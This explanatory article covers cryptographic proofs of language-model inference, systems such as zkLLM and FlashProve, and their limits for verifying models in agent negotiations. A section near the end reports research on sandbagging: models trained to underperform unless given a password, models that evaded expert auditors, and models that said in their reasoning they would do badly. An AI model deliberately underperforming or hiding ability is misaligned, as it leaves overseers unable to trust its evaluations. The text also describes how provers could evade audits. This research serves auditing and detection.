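Each layer has an attention step, in which the model scores how much each token should draw on itself and each earlier token. The softmax function turns a row of these scores, *z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>, ..., into positive shares that add up to 1. The share for *z*<sub>1</sub> is *e*<sup>*z*<sub>1</sub></sup> divided by the sum of *e*<sup>*z*</sup> over the row. A simple lookup table will not work for softmax, because each share depends on every score in the row and there are too many possible rows to list.

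zkLLM avoids the division by subtracting the same number from every score in the row. If the prover chooses this number correctly, the values of *e*<sup>*z*</sup> already add up to 1. The verifier does not need to know how the prover found the number. It only checks that the row adds up to 1, within a small rounding error.

The prover then splits each shifted score into digits. If a score is −347 and *s* is the scale, then

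*e*<sup>−347/*s*</sup> = *e*<sup>−300/*s*</sup> × *e*<sup>−40/*s*</sup> × *e*<sup>−7/*s*</sup>.

Three ten-row tables can therefore replace a thousand-row table, but each score then needs several lookups and a proof that their results were multiplied correctly.

Each attention head in a layer computes its own score for every pair of tokens, so a text of 512 tokens gives each head 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores. OPT-1.3B has 32 heads per layer, which makes more than 8 million scores per layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores but only doubles the work of multiplying by the weights.

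Liang and colleagues timed the proof of each operation separately for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using artificial inputs 512 tokens long. The totals were 41 to 59 seconds, of which softmax took 56% to 64%. The matrix products in attention took up to 10.3 seconds. Multiplying by the weights took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, although it is most of the work when a model of this size runs normally on a text this short. Activation functions took 3.0 to 5.0 seconds, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar size, took 2.6 to 3.1 seconds.

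Later systems handle softmax differently. Sable subtracts the largest score in each row and looks up the whole exponential in a single table of about 8 million entries, so it does not have to split scores into digits.

### Turning the exchange into a file

A hash function can replace the live verifier here too, a step called the Fiat–Shamir transform. In the sum-check example, the prover would hash the commitment to the weights, the prompt, the output and its first expression, 12 + 11*a* − 4*a*², and use the result as *a*. It would then add its second expression to the hash to get *b*. Changing any message would change all the random numbers after it. The finished file needs to contain only the prover's messages, since anyone can recompute the hashes.

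Without a live verifier, a cheating prover can make as many attempts as it likes and publish only one that works. In a field of 101 numbers, a false claim could have up to a 4 in 101 chance of surviving the example's two rounds, so the prover might need only about 25 attempts. Real systems therefore use fields so large that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail.

The verifier checks the proof without rerunning the model. It checks a few short expressions for each operation, evaluates formulas for the prompt and the output, and checks the proofs about the committed weights. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, zkLLM's proofs took up to 15 minutes to make but only 1 to 3 seconds to check, and they were smaller than 200 kilobytes.

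### Checking a finished answer in one pass

A language model writes one token at a time, adding each token to its input before choosing the next. Proving each step separately would mean proving much of the same computation repeatedly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by certifying the finished output instead of reproducing the generation process.

This works because each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction called the causal mask. Suppose an agent replies "We accept 44", which is three tokens long. The model has to run three times to write the reply, but once the reply exists, a single pass over the prompt and "We accept" gives the scores for all three choices. The prover then shows that each token in the reply is the one the model's rule for choosing tokens would have picked.

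*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's whole transcript, which can include several replies and the results of tools such as web searches. It attaches a separate proof to each tool result to show that the provider did not make it up. It also uses a quantisation scale that doesn't depend on the input. Otherwise, later tokens could change how the model rounded numbers at earlier positions, and a single pass over the transcript might not match what the agent had done.

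Many services pick tokens partly at random, so a dishonest provider could try different random numbers until it got a reply it liked. Sable therefore derives the random numbers from a number the client supplies. It also proves that the reply ended where the model's rules require. Otherwise, a provider could cut "We accept 44 if you pay today" down to "We accept 44" and still produce a valid proof.

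### Splitting the proof by layer

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes a separate proof for each layer. The prover commits to the numbers that pass between layers, and each proof shows that its layer correctly computed its committed outputs from its committed inputs. Neighbouring proofs share a commitment, which links them into a chain. Several computers can work on different layers at once, and none needs enough memory for the whole proof. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes. Wang measured complete layers only for models much smaller than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and estimated the times for GPT-2 itself.

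An auditor can save time by checking only some of the layers, and Wang suggests a way to choose those that affect the output most. But the full guarantee holds only if the auditor checks every layer. If the auditor skips one, the provider can replace that layer's output with any numbers. The remaining proofs will still be valid, because the later layers will have processed the false numbers correctly.

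If a provider tampers with one layer, an auditor that checks a random half of the layers has a 50% chance of catching it. If the provider does this every time, the chance of catching it at least once in five independent audits is about 97%. The auditor must choose the layers after the provider has committed to all the values passed between layers, because a provider that knows the choice in advance can tamper with the other layers without risk of being caught.

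### What a proof of inference establishes

A valid proof shows that the prover has weights that match the commitment, and that the agreed whole-number version of the model, run with those weights on this input, gives this output. It does not show that the output is true or that the model is good. If the model gives the wrong date for the Danish auction, the prover can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that answer. The owner of a very poor model can also commit to its weights and prove its outputs in the same way.

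Verifiers also need a reason to trust that the owner committed to the model it advertises. If the weights are public, anyone can check this by recomputing the commitment. But a company with secret weights could commit to a cheaper model from the start, just as the seller could commit to a false floor of 45.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that these systems prove the behaviour of a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally serve the floating-point original. Solberg compared a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the original and found that they agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. But on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A provider that wants to prove its answers with such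 a system has to serve the whole-number version.

Song proposes leaving the floating-point model as it is and proving that a random sample of its calculations is correct to within normal rounding error. This guarantee is weaker, and at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Song argues that the most common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, would affect far more of the computation than that. With stricter settings, the proofs take longer to produce.

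In a negotiation, a seller could use a proof of inference to show that its committed agent refused an offer of 36. The proof would apply only to that message and the conversation before it, and the agent might accept the same offer if the buyer worded it differently. The refusal might also come from the agent's private instructions, which are part of its input. NanoZK can hide an input behind a commitment, but a buyer who cannot read the instructions does not know whether they contain the seller's real floor of 37 or an order to refuse the first three offers.

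## FlashProve and the cost of proofs for large models in 2026

Proofs about large models used to take too long to be useful in a negotiation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2025, took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve, which Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, covers 1,024 tokens for the same model in about a minute. When it handles 24 requests together, it takes about nine seconds per request.

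Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at MIT, EPFL in Switzerland, and StarkWare, which develops proof systems for blockchains. The code is a research prototype that anyone can use for free, and Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

### Proving a model too big for one GPU

The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. zkLLM used commitments that allow hidden values to be added, while FlashProve builds its commitments from hash functions (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). In proof systems of this kind, the prover encodes the data with an error-correcting code, so that changing a single weight changes a large share of the encoded numbers, and then hashes the result to a short string. Each proof reveals the encoded numbers at some randomly chosen positions, and a prover that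 used different weights would almost certainly get some of them wrong.

Hash functions should also withstand quantum computers, which could break zkLLM's commitments. But FlashProve's proofs are much larger, at about 19 MB for one request, compared with under 200 kB for zkLLM. The buyer also has to download about 6.5 MB once for each committed model. A commitment covers about 16 million requests, which would take a single H100 almost five years to prove at FlashProve's usual speed.

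Maverick takes much less work to prove than an ordinary language model of the same size, in which every token passes through practically all the weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the one with the highest score. One additional expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's prover records and proves only the calculations that took place, so its work grows with the number of parameters used. By the same scaling, an ordinary model with 400 billion parameters would take about 24 times as long to prove.

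The proof must also show that the router chose the experts correctly. Otherwise, a provider could send each token to any expert it liked while still using the committed weights. The proof keeps the choice of experts secret because that choice could reveal something about the weights, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture.

Maverick's weights take up about 232 GB even when compressed, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. FlashProve therefore keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and passes them through the GPU a few layers at a time. A single proof contains about 2,000 sum-checks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

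Batching saves the most time. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) cites the technical report's timings of about 58 seconds for a single request and about 223 seconds for a batch of 24, or 9.3 seconds each. Batched requests take less time each because they share much of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. The two timings fit a fixed time of about 51 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. By the same formula, a batch of 64 would run at 129 tokens a second. Razzaq gives a measured rate of 123, although batches that large are unreliable on an 80 GB card. If the formula holds, increasing the batch size alone could not raise the rate above about 143 tokens a second.

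### Seventy to ninety-five times the work

Anthropic reports that proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. For the comparison, the team ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Per GPU, proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as long as processing them with vLLM, and about 94 times as long as vLLM took at the heaviest load tested.

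The vLLM figure covers only the stage in which the model processes the input text, when it can handle all the tokens at once. Generating a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the true ratio should be lower for requests with long replies.

The provider sends its reply first and makes the proof afterwards on separate hardware. 孙 points out that a customer may therefore receive and act on a tampered reply before the check fails. Two agents in a negotiation can avoid this by waiting for the proof before signing anything.

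Proving afterwards also lets a customer save money by asking for proofs of only some replies. If the customer picks 1% of the replies at random after receiving them all, the proofs add 0.7 to 0.95 times the ordinary cost of running the model, instead of 70 to 95 times. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 300 of the replies, the customer would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

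### What each proof checks

The headline speed of 110 tokens a second is calculated from all 1,024 tokens in a request's window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof certified only the first output token, by showing that the committed model gave it the highest score.

One proof can also certify a longer reply in a single pass, as in DeepProve. The team tested proofs that each certified every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in proving time. The speed was about 39.1 tokens a second, counting only the certified reply tokens, which works out to about 360 reply tokens in each window. A seller could therefore prove a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question or a counter-offer of several paragraphs in about the same time, as long as the prompt and reply together fit into 1,024 tokens, or around 750 words of English.

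These tests used a modified version of the model Meta released. The team started from a public version that stores each weight in 4 bits and converted it to whole-number arithmetic. The vLLM comparison used an 8-bit floating-point version. As with earlier systems, a provider that wants to prove its replies has to serve the whole-number version. This is easier to arrange for a test of the model's abilities, since the owner can run the whole-number version just for the test, but the score then applies to that version.

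The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token with the highest score. FlashProve would need a safeguard like Sable's to prove replies whose tokens are picked partly at random.

### What the Lean proofs cover

According to 杨, Claude did most of the complex work on FlashProve, including much of the coding and testing. Because people may find it hard to audit Claude's choices, the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. People wrote six top-level statements, and Claude worked out most of the steps needed to prove them. Lean files make up about 95% of the published code, nearly 400 MB.

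The team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. These guarantees have a small chance of failing. The tests aimed for 128-bit security, so a cheating prover should need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps of computation to get a false statement accepted.

FlashProve comes with two verifiers, a fast one written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean. A Lean proof establishes that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but this does not rule out a false proof crafted so that only the fast verifier accepts it. A buyer with a lot at stake could run the slow verifier as well.

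Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team does not promise that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code all match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read those definitions to check that they describe the intended protocol. The team has published an interactive tool to help with this.

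No part of the prover has been formally verified, so people have to audit it in the usual way. This matters more to the seller than to the buyer, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights but cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement. A faulty verifier, however, could let a dishonest seller deceive the buyer.

### How far the cost has fallen

The 14.3-hour proof came from an open-source system called VerInf, which the table sets beside FlashProve and other systems.

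| System | Model | Hardware and conditions | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU; 2,048 tokens | about 15 minutes (2.3 tokens a second) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | CPU; one inference | under 25 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion parameters | complete inference | 174 tokens a minute (2.9 a second) |
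| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | complete inference | 86 tokens a minute (1.4 a second) |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | one DGX Spark; 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours (0.02 tokens a second) |
| FlashProve (2026), single request | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 and 24 CPU cores; 1,024 tokens | 58 seconds (17.6 tokens a second) |
| FlashProve (2026), batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 and 24 CPU cores; 24 × 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds (110 tokens a second) |

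VerInf and FlashProve proved the same model, but FlashProve was about 5,700 times as fast in batches and about 900 times as fast for a single request. Some of this gap comes from hardware, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine much slower than the H100 used for FlashProve. Hardware explains less of the difference in proof size and checking time, which affect the buyer. VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check on 20 CPU cores, while FlashProve's is 19 MB and takes 17 seconds on 24 threads.

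zkLLM is the best older comparison, since it also ran on one data-centre GPU and its 13 billion parameters are close to the 17 billion that Maverick uses for each token. FlashProve is about eight times as fast on a single request and nearly 50 times as fast in batches. An H100 is a faster chip than an A100, so the improvement in the method is smaller than these ratios suggest.

The tests on GPT-2 are of little use for judging large models, because GPT-2 has less than a hundredth of the parameters that Maverick uses for each token. Figures for a single system can also vary with the set-up. DeepProve's documentation reports lower speeds, on a server with 24 CPU cores, than the paper by Gailly and colleagues. The company Attestable has published early figures for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, on one H100. These are the vendor's own figures, and noze's *Cryptographic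 proofs over inference* explains why they can't be compared directly with the results for other systems.

### A thousand test questions

Suppose a seller of an AI agent's services wants to prove that the model behind the agent answers at least 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Each question and its answer together fill a window of 1,024 tokens. The seller has already committed to the weights, and the buyer may see the answers.

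The seller has to prove 1,024,000 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, this takes about 2.6 hours on one H100 and would take less than 20 minutes on ten. The proofs total about 19 GB, which the buyer could download in 25 minutes over a 100 Mbps connection.

Checking the 1,000 proofs one after another, at 17 seconds each, would take the buyer 4.7 hours, longer than the seller needed to make them. But the 17-second figure is for a verifier using 24 CPU threads, and according to Pogorelec a single thread needs only 21 seconds. It would therefore be faster to check 24 proofs at once, with one thread for each. If the threads do not slow each other down and the computer has enough memory, all the checks would take about 15 minutes.

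If an H100 with its supporting hardware rents for $3 an hour, making the proofs costs about $8. That is trivial for a contract worth thousands of dollars but significant for a sale of about $22, the average in Anthropic's bargaining experiment. However, the seller can show the same proofs to every customer, so it pays only once per test for each version of the model.

Proving a single message in a live negotiation takes about 58 seconds, because the agent cannot share the fixed part of the work with other requests unless its provider has other customers waiting. The proofs in Roy and Singh's system, which showed only that an offer was within the sender's price limits, took 80 milliseconds. A seller who only wants to prove that its recorded floor is at least 30 does not need to involve the language model.

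### Long reasoning and agent runs

FlashProve's window is limited to 1,024 tokens. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question, and an agent working on a task for hours can use millions, so FlashProve cannot yet prove either kind of run.

A rough estimate shows what a longer window might cost. Most of the proving work grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the number of attention scores grows with its square. Let *n* be the length of the text in windows of 1,024 tokens, and let *f* be the share of proving time that goes to these scores when *n* is 1. At 9.3 seconds per window, the proving time in seconds is then

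9.3 × ((1 − *f*)*n* + *f n*²).

The right value of *f* for FlashProve is uncertain. When Liang and colleagues timed much smaller models, softmax alone took more than half the time on 512-token texts, but FlashProve may handle it more efficiently.

| Length of text | *f* = 0 | *f* = 10% | *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 1.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 102,400 tokens | 15 minutes | 2.8 hours | 13 hours |
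| 1,024,000 tokens | 2.6 hours | 11 days | 54 days |

These times are for one H100, and a provider could spread the work over many GPUs. Some models limit how far back most of their layers can attend, which would bring the cost closer to the column for *f* = 0. On these assumptions, proofs of a few thousand tokens of reasoning look affordable soon after somebody extends the window. A proof of a million-token agent run might cost a few dollars or several thousand, depending on how efficiently the system handles attention.

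The seller cannot avoid the limit by splitting a long text into windows of 1,024 tokens. The model's computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so starting in the middle of the text gives different results. The seller could instead have its agent end each window with a short summary and start the next window from it. FlashProve could prove each step, but the agent would lose most of the earlier text.

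A short window can also lower a test score, because a model that has to answer within a few hundred tokens often does worse on hard problems than it would with more room to reason. A seller can therefore prove that its agent is good at short tasks, but not how well it handles a long contract or a day of programming. The 1,024 tokens must also include the agent's private bargaining instructions and every earlier message in the conversation.

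The same limit affects one of Anthropic's suggested uses. Before a company releases new code, it could prove that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in it and had found none. If the search were split into separate short attempts, the proof would take about 2.5 hours on one H100 when all tokens count toward the million, or about 7 hours when only the model's replies do. But in each attempt the model could see no more than a page or two of code, so it would miss any flaw that depends on how distant parts of a large program work together.

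## Verified benchmark scores and which facts about a model can be proved

A test score is a claim about many answers, so proving it takes more than one proof of inference. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built the first general system for proving such scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked quickly and without interacting with the prover. The system was meant to prevent two kinds of cheating. A model's owner might announce a score that none of its models achieved. Or it might tune a model for safety, publish that model's safety scores, and then serve the untuned version because it performs better.

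In their system, the owner publishes a hash of the weights and runs the model on the test as usual. The owner then makes a proof for each question, showing that the answer came from weights with that hash. A customer who later doubts a reply can ask for a proof that it came from weights with the same hash.

The owner can combine the proofs in three ways. The simplest is to hand over all the proofs and answers and let the buyer count the correct ones. The buyer can also check things the owner didn't advertise, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more mistakes with some groups of people. But the buyer could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Alternatively, the owner can make one further proof that all the individual proofs are valid. This still reveals the answers and takes extra computation, so it mainly suits blockchains. Finally, the further proof can also cover the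 marking and reveal only the score. This is easy for multiple-choice questions and much harder for a programming test, where the proof would also have to cover running the hidden code.

South and colleagues tested small models. Proving one output took 0.1 seconds for a regression with about 30 parameters, 3.1 seconds for an image classifier with 19,800, and 142 seconds for an image generator with about a million. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single token took 46 minutes and needed a 219 GB file of proving data. At that rate, proving a thousand one-token answers would have taken 32 days. At FlashProve's speed, a thousand-question test of a model more than a million times larger takes 2.6 hours.

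Liang and colleagues prove a different kind of score, called loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text. In earlier experiments they cite, extra training on biomedical text cut a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 27% to 37%. A seller could prove an improvement like this without revealing the model's weights or training data. The same method can show whether loss differs between texts about two groups of people, or whether it is unusually low on one text, a sign that the model memorised it. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds for 512 tokens.

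### Test questions the seller has already seen

A seller that knows the audit questions can train a model to pass the test and do badly at everything else. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this attack in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. Their attacker takes the audit questions with their correct answers and adds slight variations of each question with wrong answers. A model trained on this data learns to answer the audit questions correctly and almost everything else incorrectly. With one such model, a seller could prove an accuracy of over 99% on the audit data, but the model scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

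The proof in this attack is valid. A second proof, that the owner trained the model correctly, would not help, because the attacker has manipulated the data. The attacker can also defeat statistical checks that compare the training data with the audit data, by adding extra copies of the audit questions. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) offers certificates that a private model will do well on new data, but it explicitly excludes attacks with forged training data.

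The remedy is for the seller to commit to its weights before the buyer draws fresh questions, and to prove the score only after that. Liang and colleagues use this order too, and have the two sides fix the scoring rule and the pass mark before the seller sees any questions.

The buyer can also commit to its test in advance. Before the seller commits to the weights, the buyer sends a hash of the questions, the answers and a random number, and it reveals all three afterwards. The seller then knows that the buyer did not swap in harder questions, and the buyer knows that the seller did not train on them, provided the questions had not leaked in some other way. Questions copied from a public website may already be in the model's training data. Once the buyer has revealed the test, it needs a new one for the seller's next model.

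Other customers may suspect that the seller and the first buyer agreed on the questions beforehand. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a way to rule this out when a program can generate the questions. Both sides choose the questions using unpredictable public random numbers, such as a lottery result. If the seller commits on Monday and the draw is on Tuesday, anyone can later check that the questions came from the draw. But machine-generated questions may not resemble the work the buyer has in mind.

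Even a fresh test measures a model only approximately. If the test has *n* questions, the chance that the score is more than *δ* away from the model's true success rate on questions of that kind is at most

2*e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>.

With 10,000 questions, there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the score is more than 2 percentage points from the true rate. With 1,000 questions and the same confidence, the margin is about 6 points, so a proved score of 80% only supports the claim that the true rate is at least about 74%. A seller that is allowed to keep committing to new models and taking new tests will eventually get a high score by chance, so the buyer needs to know how many attempts the seller made.

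A proof can include the marking only if a computer can do it. If people have to judge the replies, as they might for a drafted contract, Couteau and colleagues show that the buyer can re-mark a small random sample instead of trusting the seller's markers or re-marking every reply. Suppose the seller's markers grade 10,000 replies and report a score of 80%, when the true score is 75%. They must have misreported at least 500 grades, so a buyer who re-marks 60 replies at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false grade.

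Honest markers also disagree, which makes cheating harder to detect. In Couteau and colleagues' analysis, twice the average disagreement is subtracted from the exaggeration, so 2 points of disagreement reduce a 5-point exaggeration to an effective 1 point. The buyer then needs roughly 25 times as many checks. At 2.5 points of disagreement, their guarantee no longer holds.

### Which facts make good predicates

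Scores are only one kind of fact that matters in bargaining. The table ranks several kinds, starting with the easiest to state as a predicate.

| Fact | Predicate | What a proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | The committed weights fit this design | Whether all the weights do useful work |
| Output on one input | The committed weights give this reply to this prompt | Replies to other prompts |
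| A score of at least X | The committed weights answer at least X of these questions correctly | Whether the questions resemble the real task |
| Behaviour on all inputs in a small region | No input this close to the original changes the answer | Inputs outside the region |
| Ability of at most X, however anyone uses the model | None that anyone can check for a large language model | Untried prompts, tools and training |
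| Goal or reservation value | None, unless the parties agree on a program that defines it | Whether the definition matches what the party would really do |

Most proof systems make a model's size and architecture public. An owner that wants to hide the exact dimensions can pad the model with dummy layers, as Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified but Private*. But an owner could use the same padding to make a small model look large, so a proof that a model has at least 100 billion parameters is weak evidence of its quality.

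Zhong and colleagues' system, PANDA, proves claims about infinitely many inputs at once. Typically, it proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. The prover cannot test all these images, so it calculates limits on the output of each part of the network.

Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and one input *x*, which lies between 2 and 3. The first neuron outputs 2*x*, which is between 4 and 6, and the second outputs *x* − 1, which is between 1 and 2. The network subtracts the second from the first, so its output must be between 4 − 2 = 2 and 6 − 1 = 5. These few calculations cover every possible input, but the limits are loose because they ignore the fact that both neurons' outputs increase with *x*. The true output, *x* + 1, is always between 3 and 4. The method can prove that the output is at least 2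 but not that it is at least 3, although both are true. PANDA uses sloping lines instead of fixed limits, which gives tighter results, but it also fails to prove some true claims. Deciding every such claim exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in the worst case.

The largest networks that Zhong and colleagues tested had 2.9 million parameters, while an earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100. Each proof for the largest networks took less than six minutes on one processor core. That time excludes the masking that makes the proofs zero-knowledge, which they expect to add only a small constant factor. Language models that bargain are thousands of times larger than these networks, and rewording an offer changes the input far more than shifting a few pixels does.

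Other systems prove fairness from statistics over many cases, a weaker guarantee than one about every input near a given point. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes ZKAudit, which can check private models for censorship or the use of copyrighted material. It works with an image classifier and a recommendation model.

### "At least" and "at most"

A capability bound states that a model can do at least, or at most, a certain amount on a defined task. A lower bound is much easier to prove than an upper bound. To prove that a model can answer at least 800 of 1,000 questions, its owner needs 800 successful runs. The owner can use whichever prompt works best, and failed attempts with other prompts don't weaken the proof.

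The owner has to fix the prompt before seeing the questions, because a hidden prompt could otherwise contain the answers. If the model is allowed to use tools, the proof has to cover those too, as it does in Wang and colleagues' zkAgent. Otherwise, a person who knows the answers could supply them through a supposed search tool.

A proof that a model scored 300 out of 1,000 on a benchmark puts a lower bound on its ability, because it shows that the model got 300 questions right on that occasion. The model may score higher with a better prompt, more time, more attempts, a new tool or a little extra training. An upper bound would have to cover everything anyone might try, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5120</sup> possible prompts of 1,024 tokens.

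This matters because some bargains need an upper bound on what an agent can do. A company selling its agent needs to show that the agent is good enough, but a party trying to reassure a rival has to show that its agent *cannot* do something, such as break into the rival's computers. That party could also commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere. Limits on the computing power behind a model offer an indirect upper bound, since they do not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

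### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score is even weaker evidence if the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this because its owner trained it to, or because it has learned that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which did not know which ones these were, could read transcripts, try new prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, and two when it was also allowed to train them. The underperforming models were hard to catch because the first team had trained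 them to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes.

Training on one worked example of a correct answer restored every underperforming model to its full ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. Models that underperform for reasons of their own, rather than because of a password, might also be harder to restore.

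A score well below chance may be a sign that a model is doing badly on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, somebody who guesses gets about 25 right and has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A model that scores this low is probably identifying the right answers and avoiding them. Psychologists use this test on patients suspected of faking memory loss. But when the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) were told to do badly, they favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. The test can miss this behaviour.

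*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that changes to the surrounding text can also lead a model to underperform, without any special training. Programming tasks were less affected, and some models stated in their reasoning that they would do badly and then wrote correct code. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that the knowledge behind better methods for finding hidden ability could also help someone train a model to resist them.

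Zero-knowledge proofs could still make a claimed upper bound more credible. A rival could choose twenty prompts and a few worked examples, and the owner could prove that the committed model stayed below the bound with every prompt, and again after training on the examples. This would show only that those attempts failed, which would be useful evidence if the rival chose them well, but the rival could not inspect the weights to decide what to try next.

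### Goals and reservation values

No accepted method exists for reading a goal from a model's weights and turning it into a predicate. Researchers can train a probe, a simple detector for a pattern in a model's internal activity, and an owner could prove that a given probe stayed below its alarm threshold on given inputs. But the proof would be only as informative as the probe. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also flagged harmless models that had learned odd habits such as using double negatives. *Propensities Please* (2026) brings out hidden tendencies by training models on specially written documents and watching how they behave, so it does not provide a check on the weights either.

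A seller's floor raises the same difficulty when the seller is an AI agent. In the running example, the seller needs to give the buyer a reason not to offer 10. The agent's instructions may set the floor at 37, but the agent might not follow them, and its owner might accept less. There are still at least three ways to prove something useful about the floor.

### A program that calculates the floor

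The seller can commit to a short program that calculates its floor price, and to the data the program uses. Suppose the program takes the larger of the seller's cost, 37, and the best price available elsewhere, 31. The seller proves that the result is at least 30. A buyer who trusts the program and the data will now offer 37.

The proof doesn't show that the data is true or that the seller is willing to act on the result. A seller whose program returns 37 can still accept 20 if that is the only offer.

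If the "program" is a language model that answers a question about its lowest price, the seller could try a hundred wordings and prove only the reply with the highest figure. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the wording after the seller has committed to the model and its instructions. Even then, the model's answer about its lowest price may be false. The agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments often misstated their price limits, and a proof of inference would have certified those statements as genuine outputs.

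### Testing all 64 offers

Since there are only 64 possible prices, the seller can instead run its agent once at each price and prove every decision. An agent with a floor of 37 should refuse prices from 0 to 36 and accept those from 37 to 63. At FlashProve's batch speed, all 64 proofs would take about ten minutes on one H100.

Showing all 64 decisions would reveal the exact floor. To show only that the floor is at least 30, the seller proves that its agent refuses every offer from 0 to 29, without revealing the other 34 decisions. These refusals, unlike the program's result, are the behaviour the buyer cares about.

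But each proof covers only one wording at one point in one conversation. Even with a single wording, proving the agent's decisions for every possible sequence of four offers would take 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) runs and almost five years on one H100. The owner could also train the agent to refuse low prices only when it recognises the wording used in the proof. If the agent chooses its words partly at random, it might accept the identical message next time, even after a proved refusal.

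The seller can close these gaps by limiting what the agent decides. The language model can discuss the deal freely, but a separate program makes the final decision and takes only the price as input. That program has only 64 possible inputs, so 64 results describe it completely, and the proof no longer needs to involve a language model.

The owner still chooses the rule. For example, a seller willing to accept as little as 10 could deploy a program that refuses any offer below 45, and prove that it does. The buyer's best final offer is then 45, provided the seller cannot overrule or replace the program. If the seller can, the buyer may hold out for a lower price, and the proof loses most of its value.

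### Records signed by somebody else

The third approach is to prove facts about the world that limit the floor. If a supplier has signed a digital invoice for 37, the seller can prove in zero knowledge that it holds an invoice for these goods, for at least 30, signed by some company on an agreed list. The buyer doesn't learn the exact amount or which supplier signed it.

This proof does not involve the model, so the choice of prompt cannot affect it. But the invoice shows what the seller paid, which may not be what it would now accept. A seller with a warehouse of ripening fruit might accept 10 for fruit that cost it 37. It might also have received an undisclosed rebate of 27, or have a friendly supplier who signs inflated invoices.

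Luck and colleagues suggest a similar use of signatures for training data. Each person would sign their own record, and the model's owner would prove that every record came from a different person, so the owner could not secretly duplicate records. They leave open how to do this efficiently and how to prove it secure against other kinds of forgery.

Similarly, a buyer can use bank records to prove that it has at least 52 in an account, and so could pay that much. The same records can't prove that it could pay no more than 52, because it may have other accounts or be able to borrow.

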